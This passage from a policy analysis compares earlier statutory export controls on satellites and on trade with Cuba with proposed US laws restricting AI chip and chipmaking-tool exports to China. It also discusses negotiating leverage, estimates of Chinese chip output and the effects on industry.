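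Congress reversed that decision in the defense act for fiscal year 1999, which Clinton signed on 17 October 1998. From March 1999, the act placed all satellites and related items on the munitions list, the State Department's list of military goods. A president can normally take an item off that list after giving Congress 30 days' notice. The act took away this power for satellites, so only another law could take them off.

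The change applied to every country, although Congress was worried about China. An American company needed the State Department's permission to sell a satellite part to Canada or France, and often needed it to discuss a design with a customer there. Canada's Radarsat-2 project switched from an American to an Italian supplier for the satellite's main body because of the restrictions.

Congress took more than 14 years to undo the law. In June 2009 the House passed a bill that would have returned the decision to the president, but the Senate did not act. The Defense and State departments reported in April 2012 that most communications satellites could safely leave the munitions list. The defense act for fiscal year 2013, which became law in January 2013, gave the president the power to move them off the list. The administration then had to write the rules, and the main change took effect on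 10 November 2014, 16 years after Congress fixed the category.

The 2013 act kept a ban on sending satellites to China, North Korea and state sponsors of terrorism, or launching them there, with a narrow waiver. Congress now decided separately which countries were dangerous and how the government should treat satellites sold to everybody else, two questions it had combined in 1998.

### The dispute over lost satellite sales

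American companies lost a large part of the satellite market in these years, but estimates of how much vary widely. *The Economist* printed an estimate in 2008 that the American share of commercial satellite-making fell from 83 per cent before the change to 50 per cent. In another estimate, which the aerospace industry often quoted, the share fell from 73 per cent in 1995 to 25 per cent in 2005. The two estimates count different things, and a typical year has only a couple of dozen large commercial orders, so a few contracts can change the share considerably.

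The industry blamed the law. Its best evidence is what competitors did. Alcatel, and later its successor Thales Alenia Space, advertised satellites without controlled American parts, and Chinese rockets launched some of them, including Apstar 6 in 2005 and Chinasat 6B in 2007. These customers had a specific reason to avoid American suppliers. (The satellites turned out to contain some controlled American parts after all, and the company that had supplied them paid a penalty of $8 million in 2013.)

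The decline had other causes too. The second estimate starts four years before the law took effect, so some of the decline it measures may be unrelated to the law. Orders fell everywhere after the telecommunications crash of 2000 and 2001. European manufacturers had merged into larger firms with government support, and would probably have won more contracts even without the law. The law very likely cost American firms sales, especially small suppliers that could not afford export lawyers, but nobody has convincingly measured how much of the loss it caused.

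The law's benefit is just as hard to measure. American satellites stopped flying on Chinese rockets, as supporters wanted. But those rockets had a long run of successful launches after 1996, either because of the advice the engineers gave before the law or China's own work.

The mistake lasted because the law fixed the category. Officials could not reclassify a satellite for a Canadian telephone company even when they thought it did not belong among weapons. The computer law, by contrast, let a president correct an obviously outdated limit, even if the official report on the change was poor.

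### The codified embargo on Cuba

The embargo on Cuba began with presidential orders in the early 1960s, and the Treasury Department ran it under regulations from 1963. In February 1996, Cuban fighter jets shot down two small civilian planes, killing four people from a Miami exile group. President Clinton signed the Helms-Burton Act on 12 March.

The act keeps the embargo "as in effect on March 1, 1996" in place, including all restrictions in the Treasury's regulations. The president can suspend it only after determining that Cuba has a transition government in power that meets the act's criteria, which exclude any government that includes Fidel or Raúl Castro.

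On its face this is the strictest of the three laws. But the regulations that Congress froze prohibit transactions with Cuba "except as specifically authorized" by the Treasury Secretary, through licences or new regulations. By codifying the regulations whole, Congress also codified the power to make exceptions to them. Successive presidents have used it in both directions:

| Year | President | Change made without repealing the act |
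|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Clinton | Let Americans send money to relatives again and restored direct charter flights |
| 2004 | Bush | Cut family visits from once a year to once every three years |
| 2009 | Obama | Removed the limits on family visits and on money sent to relatives |
| 2015 | Obama | Let travellers in 12 categories go without applying for a licence, and eased telecommunications sales |
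| 2019 | Trump | Ended group educational trips and visits by cruise ship |
| 2022 | Biden | Allowed group educational trips again |

The first real test came in 1998, when Clinton loosened the restrictions on money transfers and charter flights. These restrictions had been in force on 1 March 1996, so Congress had codified them about two years earlier. Some members of Congress argued in 2015 that Obama had gone beyond making exceptions and was dismantling the embargo, but his rules stayed in force until his successor changed them.

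Obama could license exceptions to the Cuba embargo but could not remove the underlying ban. He asked Congress to end the embargo, and it did not. Congress has also narrowed the licensing power since 1996. In 2000 it confined travel to the 12 categories, so no president can license ordinary tourism. That year it also allowed food exports, with conditions on payment, and American food sales to Cuba reached about $700 million in 2008.

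The embargo's cost is easier to estimate than the cost of codifying it. The US International Trade Commission calculated in 2001 that American companies would have exported between $658 million and $1 billion a year to Cuba in the late 1990s without sanctions, less than 0.5 per cent of all American exports. Most of that loss would have occurred without Helms-Burton, since the embargo was already 34 years old when the act passed. The act added uncertainty for companies, which can enter the Cuban market under one president's licences and lose their business under the next.

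### The same clauses in the chip bills

| | Computers | Satellites | Cuba |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Congress fixed | A speed limit for notices | A place on the munitions list | The restrictions in force on 1 March 1996 |
| Who could loosen it | The president, after a report and a wait | Congress | The executive, by licence or rule |
| Time to the first loosening | 26 months | 16 years | About 2 years |
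| Status in 2026 | Still in the U.S. Code | Changed in 2013 | Still in force |

The June 2026 text of the AI OVERWATCH Act combines features of all three designs. For at least the first two years, the ban on restricted chips would work like the satellite law, because BIS would have to refuse every licence and only Congress could change the category. After that, it would work more like the computer law, because officials could raise the limits by following a procedure. Officials could still license exports of covered chips such as the H200, just as they kept the power to license trade with Cuba.

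But the June text forbids general licences for covered chips, which rules out the easiest method presidents used to loosen the Cuba restrictions. Obama's travel changes relied on such licences. The text also freezes only the definitions in BIS's rules, so it does not carry BIS's discretion over top chips into the statute. A bill that simply made the January 2026 rule law could repeat what happened with Cuba, because that rule consists largely of instructions for deciding when to approve a licence.

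### Where the comparison with AI chips is weak

American companies should lose less business outside China under a chip ban than they did under the satellite law. Foreign rivals replaced American satellites almost at once, but buyers of AI chips have fewer alternatives, since Huawei cannot yet make enough even for China. The satellite law also burdened sales to allies, while the June text bans sales only to adversaries and would loosen some controls elsewhere. Lost sales in China could still be much larger than the satellite makers' losses, because the AI chip market is much bigger.

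Computing power is growing quickly now, as it was in the 1990s, but the technology is spreading differently. The 1997 limit failed because cheap desktops came to exceed it. Gaming cards are the closest consumer product to an AI chip, and they are improving more slowly. Nvidia's best had a TPP of about 5,300 in October 2022 and 6,700 in January 2025. If that pace continued, a gaming card would reach the 21,000 limit for restricted chips in about 2035. This estimate rests on only two products, and both already exceed the lower limit for new chips, so the Act's exclusion for chips not meant for data centres is very important. Still, the chip limits are more likely to fall behind the best data-centre chips than to cover home computers.

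Clusters are a closer parallel, because GAO's objection in 2000 to controlling single machines also applies to any limit on single chips. The Act's bandwidth limits partly address that objection, and the 1997 act had no such limits. A cluster that can train a leading AI model also needs many thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, so it is harder to assemble unnoticed than a useful cluster was in 2000, when a few dozen office computers were enough.

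Cuba is the weakest comparison economically, because it is a small market, no American industry depended on it, and exporters could largely ignore changes in the rules. The case is mainly useful for showing how much power an executive can keep when Congress codifies a regulation that already contains exceptions.

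## Bargaining with China, allies and industry when the limits are in law

The Trump administration has treated AI chips as something to trade. It has offered them to China, held them back and put a price on them, each time by changing its own policy. A statutory ban would take the most powerful chips out of the talks. That might weaken the American position by leaving negotiators with less to offer, but it might also strengthen it, because Beijing could no longer hope to get the chips by holding out.

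### What the president would give up

Under the June 2026 text of the AI OVERWATCH Act, BIS would have to refuse every licence to sell B200s to China, so the president could not offer the chip in return for a concession. Threatening to cut off B200s would not work either, since China would have no lawful supply to lose. With no sales, the government also could not collect a charge like the 25 per cent it now takes on H200s.

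The president would keep more freedom over the H200. BIS could still refuse any licence, so the president could still threaten to withhold the chips, but an offer to allow sales would be worth less than it is now. The final bill's 50 per cent cap would limit how many chips the president could promise, and the June text's cut-off date would confine the offer to ageing products.

The lost revenue would be small. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips in one quarter of 2026, so a 25 per cent charge on the full price would have raised about $600 million. The president would also keep other bargaining tools with Beijing, including tariffs, sanctions and BIS's company blacklists.

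### Selling chips to keep China dependent

David Sacks and Nvidia want the president to be able to allow sales because they think sales hold back China's chip industry. Most Chinese AI developers have built their software on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and would have to rewrite and retest it to use Huawei's chips. Few will switch if they can buy from Nvidia. Huawei then earns less at home and has fewer customers to find faults in its software, while Nvidia earns money for research.

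In Taipei in May 2025, Jensen Huang called the export controls a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had dropped from 95 per cent to 50 per cent in four years. That July, Howard Lutnick said the United States should sell enough chips for Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Dependence also gives a government bargaining power, because it can threaten to cut off the customer's supply.

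Chinese customers will come to depend on American chips only if they trust the supply, but the threat to cut it off works only if Washington is ready to do so. The H20 ban of April 2025 showed Chinese companies that they could lose their supplier overnight, and they did not forget this when Washington lifted the ban three months later.

David Feith, a former National Security Council official who supports the chip bills, also disputes the idea that controls are what drive China to make its own chips. In *AI and the American Dream*, his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) points out that China built world-class industries in solar panels, batteries, electric vehicles and drones without comparable American controls. Those cases show that Beijing does not need an embargo to pursue self-reliance. An embargo could still strengthen that effort, because a Chinese cloud company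 that can't buy Nvidia's chips has more reason to put up with Huawei's.

### Why a ban might help a negotiator

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain by being unable to give way. If a buyer can prove that he can pay at most $300,000 for a house, the seller has to accept that or find someone else. The buyer's limit is a credible commitment, meaning a position the other side believes because abandoning it would be impossible or very damaging. A commitment works only if the other side can see it and still prefers the remaining deal to none.

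In Schelling's example, if the executive is free to negotiate, foreign governments may expect it to give in eventually. If a law fixes the executive's position and Congress will not change the law in time, those governments can see that the executive cannot give in.

Robert Putnam, a political scientist, described the same situation as a two-level game in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). A leader bargains with a foreign government at one table and, at another, with the people at home who must approve any agreement. The leader's "win-set", in Putnam's term, is the set of agreements those people would approve. Two governments can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap. A smaller win-set can get a leader better terms, because the other side has to make the concessions, but it also raises the risk that no deal is possible.

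Today the president needs nobody's approval to loosen a chip rule, so almost any chip sale is in the American win-set, the range of deals that could win approval at home. A statutory ban on selling Blackwell chips to China would remove those sales from the win-set. A president could still promise them to Xi Jinping and ask Congress to agree. If Congress refused, the United States would break the promise even though the president had meant to keep it, which Putnam called involuntary defection.

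### A negotiation over rare earths

Suppose China has restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars and missiles, and the United States wants supplies restored. The two governments are considering two deals. The scores are invented and measure how much better off each country would be under each deal than with no deal.

| Outcome | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Rare earths in return for lower tariffs | 6 | 2 |
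| Rare earths in return for lower tariffs and Blackwell licences | 2 | 6 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 |

Without a ban, both deals are possible. Xi can hold out for the licences because he knows that the president would rather have a payoff of 2 than 0. The president can insist that Blackwell is not for sale, but Xi has seen American chip policy change before. A statutory ban rules out the deal with licences. Xi must then choose between a payoff of 2 and 0, so he should accept lower tariffs alone, and the United States gets 6.

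The ban does harm if China values its hold over rare earths more than lower tariffs. Taking three points off both of China's scores makes the tariff deal worth −1 to China and the deal with licences worth 3. Only the deal with licences now leaves both countries better off. If a ban rules it out, both countries get nothing, and American carmakers go without magnets.

An early end date also weakens the commitment. Using the original scores, suppose Xi sees an even chance that Washington will sell Blackwells once the president can change the limits. Waiting is then worth 3 to China (half of 6) before subtracting anything for the delay, which is more than the 2 it could get immediately.

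### Chips in the talks between Trump and Xi

The H20 chip is the best evidence for leaving the executive free to bargain with chip controls. China restricted rare-earth exports in April 2025, during the tariff dispute, and American manufacturers soon ran short of magnets. After the administration allowed H20 sales again in July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the chip controls had been a "negotiating chip" in the Geneva and London talks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also linked the sales to the magnets. Washington may have needed a chip concession to get a deal, though neither government has shown that the talks would have failed without one.

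In September 2025, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which automatically extended its blacklist to any company at least half owned by a listed one. China then announced sweeping new controls on rare earths. When Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, the two governments agreed to suspend both measures for a year, so the American rule lasted about six weeks. This was the meeting's main trade in export controls, and it did not involve AI chips. Trump had said beforehand that he might discuss Blackwell chips, but he said afterwards that he and Xi had not discussed them.

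Feith considers the suspension a mistake because it let blacklisted companies resume buying through their subsidiaries. If the rule had been a statute, Trump could not have suspended it. China might then have gone ahead with its rare-earth controls, or never announced them, knowing that they could not get the rule withdrawn. The episode fits both arguments, but it showed Beijing that pressure on rare earths could get an American export control suspended.

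The December 2025 decision to allow H200 sales to China looks like a poor trade. Trump said he had told Xi about the sales and that Xi had responded positively, but Trump named no Chinese concession in return, and neither side has published one.

By the time Xi made a state visit to Washington in September 2026, the chip bills were part of the Senate's draft defense bill. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes a press conference at which Senate Democrats demanded a vote. Chuck Schumer said Trump was the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls". Elizabeth Warren wanted Congress to set the policy by law so that it would not depend on talks that included technology executives. A White House spokesman replied that the administration ran "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history".

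A pending bill can also help a negotiator. Trump could have told Xi that Congress was about to stop him from offering Blackwell chips and that Beijing should settle first. But in July the administration had not publicly stated its view of the bills, according to a news item that the Office of Senator Banks (2026) reposted. Beijing could therefore still hope that the president would block them.

### Beijing's refusal to buy

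China's government has repeatedly told its companies not to buy chips that Washington had just allowed. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, and officials then discouraged companies from ordering it. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remark about addiction had offended senior leaders. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter ending that October.

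The H200 did somewhat better. According to Roll Call, Nvidia told investors that H200 sales in China made up less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026. It has also said that the licences granted in May attracted little interest. Sales were much higher in the third quarter, but then Nvidia stopped shipping.

Feith suggests three possible reasons for Beijing's reluctance. Some officials may want to make Chinese developers use Huawei's chips, and others may be holding out for Blackwells. Chinese companies may also already be getting better chips by smuggling them or renting them abroad. Chinese companies asked for 3.4 million American chips, so the reluctance seems to come more from the government than from the buyers.

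If Beijing wants to protect Huawei, offers of H200s will win few concessions and will not make China dependent on American chips, so the president would lose little by giving up the power to make them. If Beijing is waiting for Blackwells, it has reason to wait only because a president can approve them, which supports a firm ban. Smuggling weakens the case for presidential discretion, because buyers who already have the chips will not give anything in return for permission. It also weakens the case for a ban, which would not stop smuggled chips from arriving.

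Beijing objects to the bills. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported its reaction in July, when the Senate moved to put three export control measures aimed at China, including the AI OVERWATCH Act, in the defense bill. The criticism doesn't prove that Beijing wants H200s, because the measures also cover chipmaking machines, which China finds harder to replace.

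### How far Chinese chips lag behind

Both sides need to know how good Chinese chips are and how many China can make. Supporters of controls rely on estimates by Chris McGuire for the Council on Foreign Relations and by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Feith cites both, along with an estimate of smuggling by the research group Epoch AI. Bloomberg reported Huawei's production plans in September 2025, and Huang gave his view the same month. Nearly all of these sources have a stake in the argument.

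| Claim | Source | Interest or position |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's best chips are 5 to 8 times as powerful as Huawei's, and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027 | Council on Foreign Relations, from public data and company roadmaps | McGuire wants to keep the controls |
| In 2026 Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s, and the United States 6.89 million | Institute for Progress | Argued against selling China a cut-down Blackwell |
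| Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026 | Bloomberg, from unnamed sources | Huawei gains if customers think it can deliver |
| Smugglers brought China the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s through 2025 | Epoch AI | Its funders include supporters of AI safety work |
| China is "nanoseconds behind" the United States | Jensen Huang | Nvidia wants to sell there |

The B300 is an upgraded Blackwell chip. The H100 is the H200's predecessor and has the same computing speed. The 17-fold gap is between the chips the companies planned for 2027, Nvidia's Rubin Ultra and Huawei's Ascend 960, but neither company had delivered its chip when McGuire made the comparison.

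Huawei reportedly plans a somewhat higher output than the Institute for Progress expects. Based on published 16-bit speeds, a 910C is about a third as fast as a B300, so 600,000 of them would equal roughly 200,000 B300s. That would still be only about 3 per cent of the American total.

Comparing single chips makes China look weaker than it is. In 2025 Huawei began selling a system that links 384 of its chips. SemiAnalysis calculated that it had about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip system but used almost four times as much electricity. China has plenty of electricity, so its developers can make up for some of the gap in quality by using more chips, if Huawei can make enough of them.

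Licences can therefore matter a great deal. BIS had approved 879,868 chips for China by May 2026. If all of them were H200s, their combined 8-bit speed would equal that of about 390,000 B300s, between 2.4 and 6 times what the Institute for Progress expects Huawei to make in 2026. Epoch AI's middle estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100 equivalents was about a third of China's computing power, which implies a total of about 2 million H100 equivalents. Delivering every approved chip would have raised that total by around 44 per cent.

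These figures make it harder to argue that Washington must sell now or lose the market to Huawei, because Huawei cannot yet supply it. For the same reason, American chips could be valuable in a negotiation, and a supporter of flexible controls can reasonably argue that the president should not give them up without getting something in return. But selling them also appears to have a serious drawback, since China would gain the computing power it is least able to produce.

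### The MATCH Act and the allies

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act covers the machines that make chips. China buys many of them from ASML in the Netherlands and from Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron. China cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, but it can buy many older ones that use deep ultraviolet light. Chinese factories can make fairly advanced chips with some of these older machines by exposing a wafer several times.

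According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), the April version of the bill would have stopped sales and servicing of critical tools for advanced Chinese factories, including those of SMIC, Huawei and the memory maker YMTC. It would also have restricted two other chipmakers, Hua Hong and CXMT, for the first time.

The *MATCH Act*, a 2026 US House bill, would give allied governments 150 days from enactment to adopt matching controls. By that deadline, American officials would have to either certify to Congress that every allied supplier country had done so or move to unilateral controls. Commerce would use the foreign direct product rule, which can apply to ASML's machines because an ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes their light sources.

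The sponsors are applying Schelling's idea to friendly governments. *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Rep. Goodlander's office, describes the deadline as leverage for diplomacy. An American negotiator can tell the Dutch that the controls are coming anyway and that the only choice left is who writes them. The version of the bill it describes also had a national security waiver for cases where talks needed more time, which makes the deadline less believable.

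The final text, in the defense bill, is softer than the bill introduced in the US Congress, which called for licences to service machines under "a licensing policy of denial". According to *Jetten says Europe must decide 'our own economic future' on MATCH Act* (Stan, 2026), the defense bill requires a licence for servicing, exempts factories in China with non-Chinese owners, and ends the rules after five years. McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld that the bill would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can buy now.

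The change to servicing matters because these machines need constant attention from the engineers who built them. FDD Action (2026), which campaigns for the bill, argued that ending servicing could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. If officials can approve it case by case, servicing will end only if they choose to refuse. Unless the final text requires them to refuse, the president could use permits that keep Chinese factories running as a new bargaining tool.

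The Dutch government has publicly opposed the bill. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "disproportionate and unacceptable" and promised to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami (Faisal 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*). His trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, flew to Washington on 9 December to lobby officials and lawmakers. He had little room to win changes because the House and Senate texts already contained identical export control provisions, as Stan reports.

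Japan does not seem to have run a similar public campaign, although its toolmakers also have a lot to lose. It has controlled 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023, after talks with the Biden administration, and the Netherlands tightened its own rules that year. In December 2024 BIS exempted both countries from a new rule on foreign-made tools. Quiet bargaining thus produced real controls, but they don't fully match American ones, and Feith complains that both countries still sell China tools that American companies may not sell.

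A statutory deadline may win more concessions from allies than another round of talks, but it also makes compromise harder. If the Dutch agreed to restrict new machines but not spare parts, American officials could accept that under a BIS rule. Under the MATCH Act, they would have to either certify that the Dutch controls had "the same practical effect", which could require reading those words loosely, or impose their own controls on an ally.

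### The exemption for trusted American companies

The AI OVERWATCH Act's exemption for trusted companies would also affect bargaining with friendly governments. Under the U.S. House's June text, these companies would not need the usual licence for chips they install and control in most other countries. This includes Blackwells, because restricted chips are also covered chips under the Act.

BIS would have 90 days to consult the public and write the standards. The standards would include the limits on foreign ownership and on computing power abroad, yearly audits or attestations, and a preference for chips from factories that support American manufacturing. BIS would also have to consider extending the exemption to certain allied countries.

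An American cloud provider could then build a data centre in the United Arab Emirates, for example, without waiting for BIS to license the chips. The White House would lose some influence over the host government, because it could no longer ask for investment or security promises in return for that licence. It would keep its influence over sales to local companies, which would still need licences.

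It is unclear whether the final defense bill kept the exemption. Neither Shepardson and Freifeld nor The Business Times mentions it in their accounts of the final text. If Congress dropped it, American companies would still have a smaller exemption under the November rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). This smaller exemption is easier to qualify for, but it covers only the five countries with a high risk of diversion, and BIS can withdraw it.

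### A stable ban or changing rules

A sudden change of policy can cost a chipmaker billions of dollars. In the quarter that ended in April 2025, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s before BIS began requiring a licence. It then took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and orders it could no longer use, and was unable to ship another $2.5 billion worth. AMD expected a charge of up to $800 million on its chip for China. The government reversed itself in July and gave Nvidia permission to sell, but Nvidia received few orders.

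If a ban had been in force from the start, Nvidia would never have designed the H20, so it would have avoided the $4.5 billion charge but made no H20 sales. Nvidia's total revenue from China, including gaming cards, was $17.1 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025. Changing rules are probably still better for Nvidia than a fixed ban, as long as it can sell for part of the time. Huang's estimate of the Chinese market in 2025, $50 billion a year, should be treated with more caution than the company's accounts, since he was arguing for the right to sell there.

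Other companies have more to gain from stable rules. A cloud provider in Malaysia that is planning a data centre needs to know which customers it can serve, and it earns nothing from Nvidia's sales to China. American AI developers would benefit if chips intended for China went to them. That may help explain why Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and buys a lot of computing power, stood apart from the industry's lobbying against the bills, as Roll Call notes.

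The MATCH Act exposes ASML to both the lost sales of a ban and the uncertainty of changing rules. Faisal reports that the company expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue, compared with more than a third in 2024, when Chinese customers were buying ahead of new controls. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) cites the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad as estimating that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. That is close to everything ASML sells in China in a year, so the real loss should be smaller now that foreign-owned factories are exempt. But ASML would have to keep asking for permission to service machines it has already sold, without knowing whether it would get it. Stan reports that the company also told Dutch members of parliament that the curbs could backfire and lead China to retaliate.

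Industry groups make a broader claim about market share. In a September letter to congressional leaders, a group led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD and Google, argued that even an impression of growing government control over American technology does damage. The group wrote mainly to oppose the Chip Security Act, another bill in the defense package. The bill would give the Commerce Department a year to require proof, such as audits or location checks, that chips sold abroad have not reached smugglers. Foreign buyers may well dislike chips that report their location, and they could turn to other suppliers once those suppliers have enough to sell.

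Feith replies that Nvidia's share of chip sales in China is the wrong measure of American success. Cloud services, AI models and applications also earn money, and Chinese companies could use American chips to compete with American companies in all three. This is a good answer for the United States as a whole, but it doesn't address the loss to Nvidia, which sells chips. Nvidia's short-term loss is probably limited, because demand elsewhere has been strong enough to absorb most of the advanced chips it can get made. The risk is greater in the 2030s, when a generation of Chinese engineers may have learned to program on Huawei's chips and Huawei may have enough chips to export.
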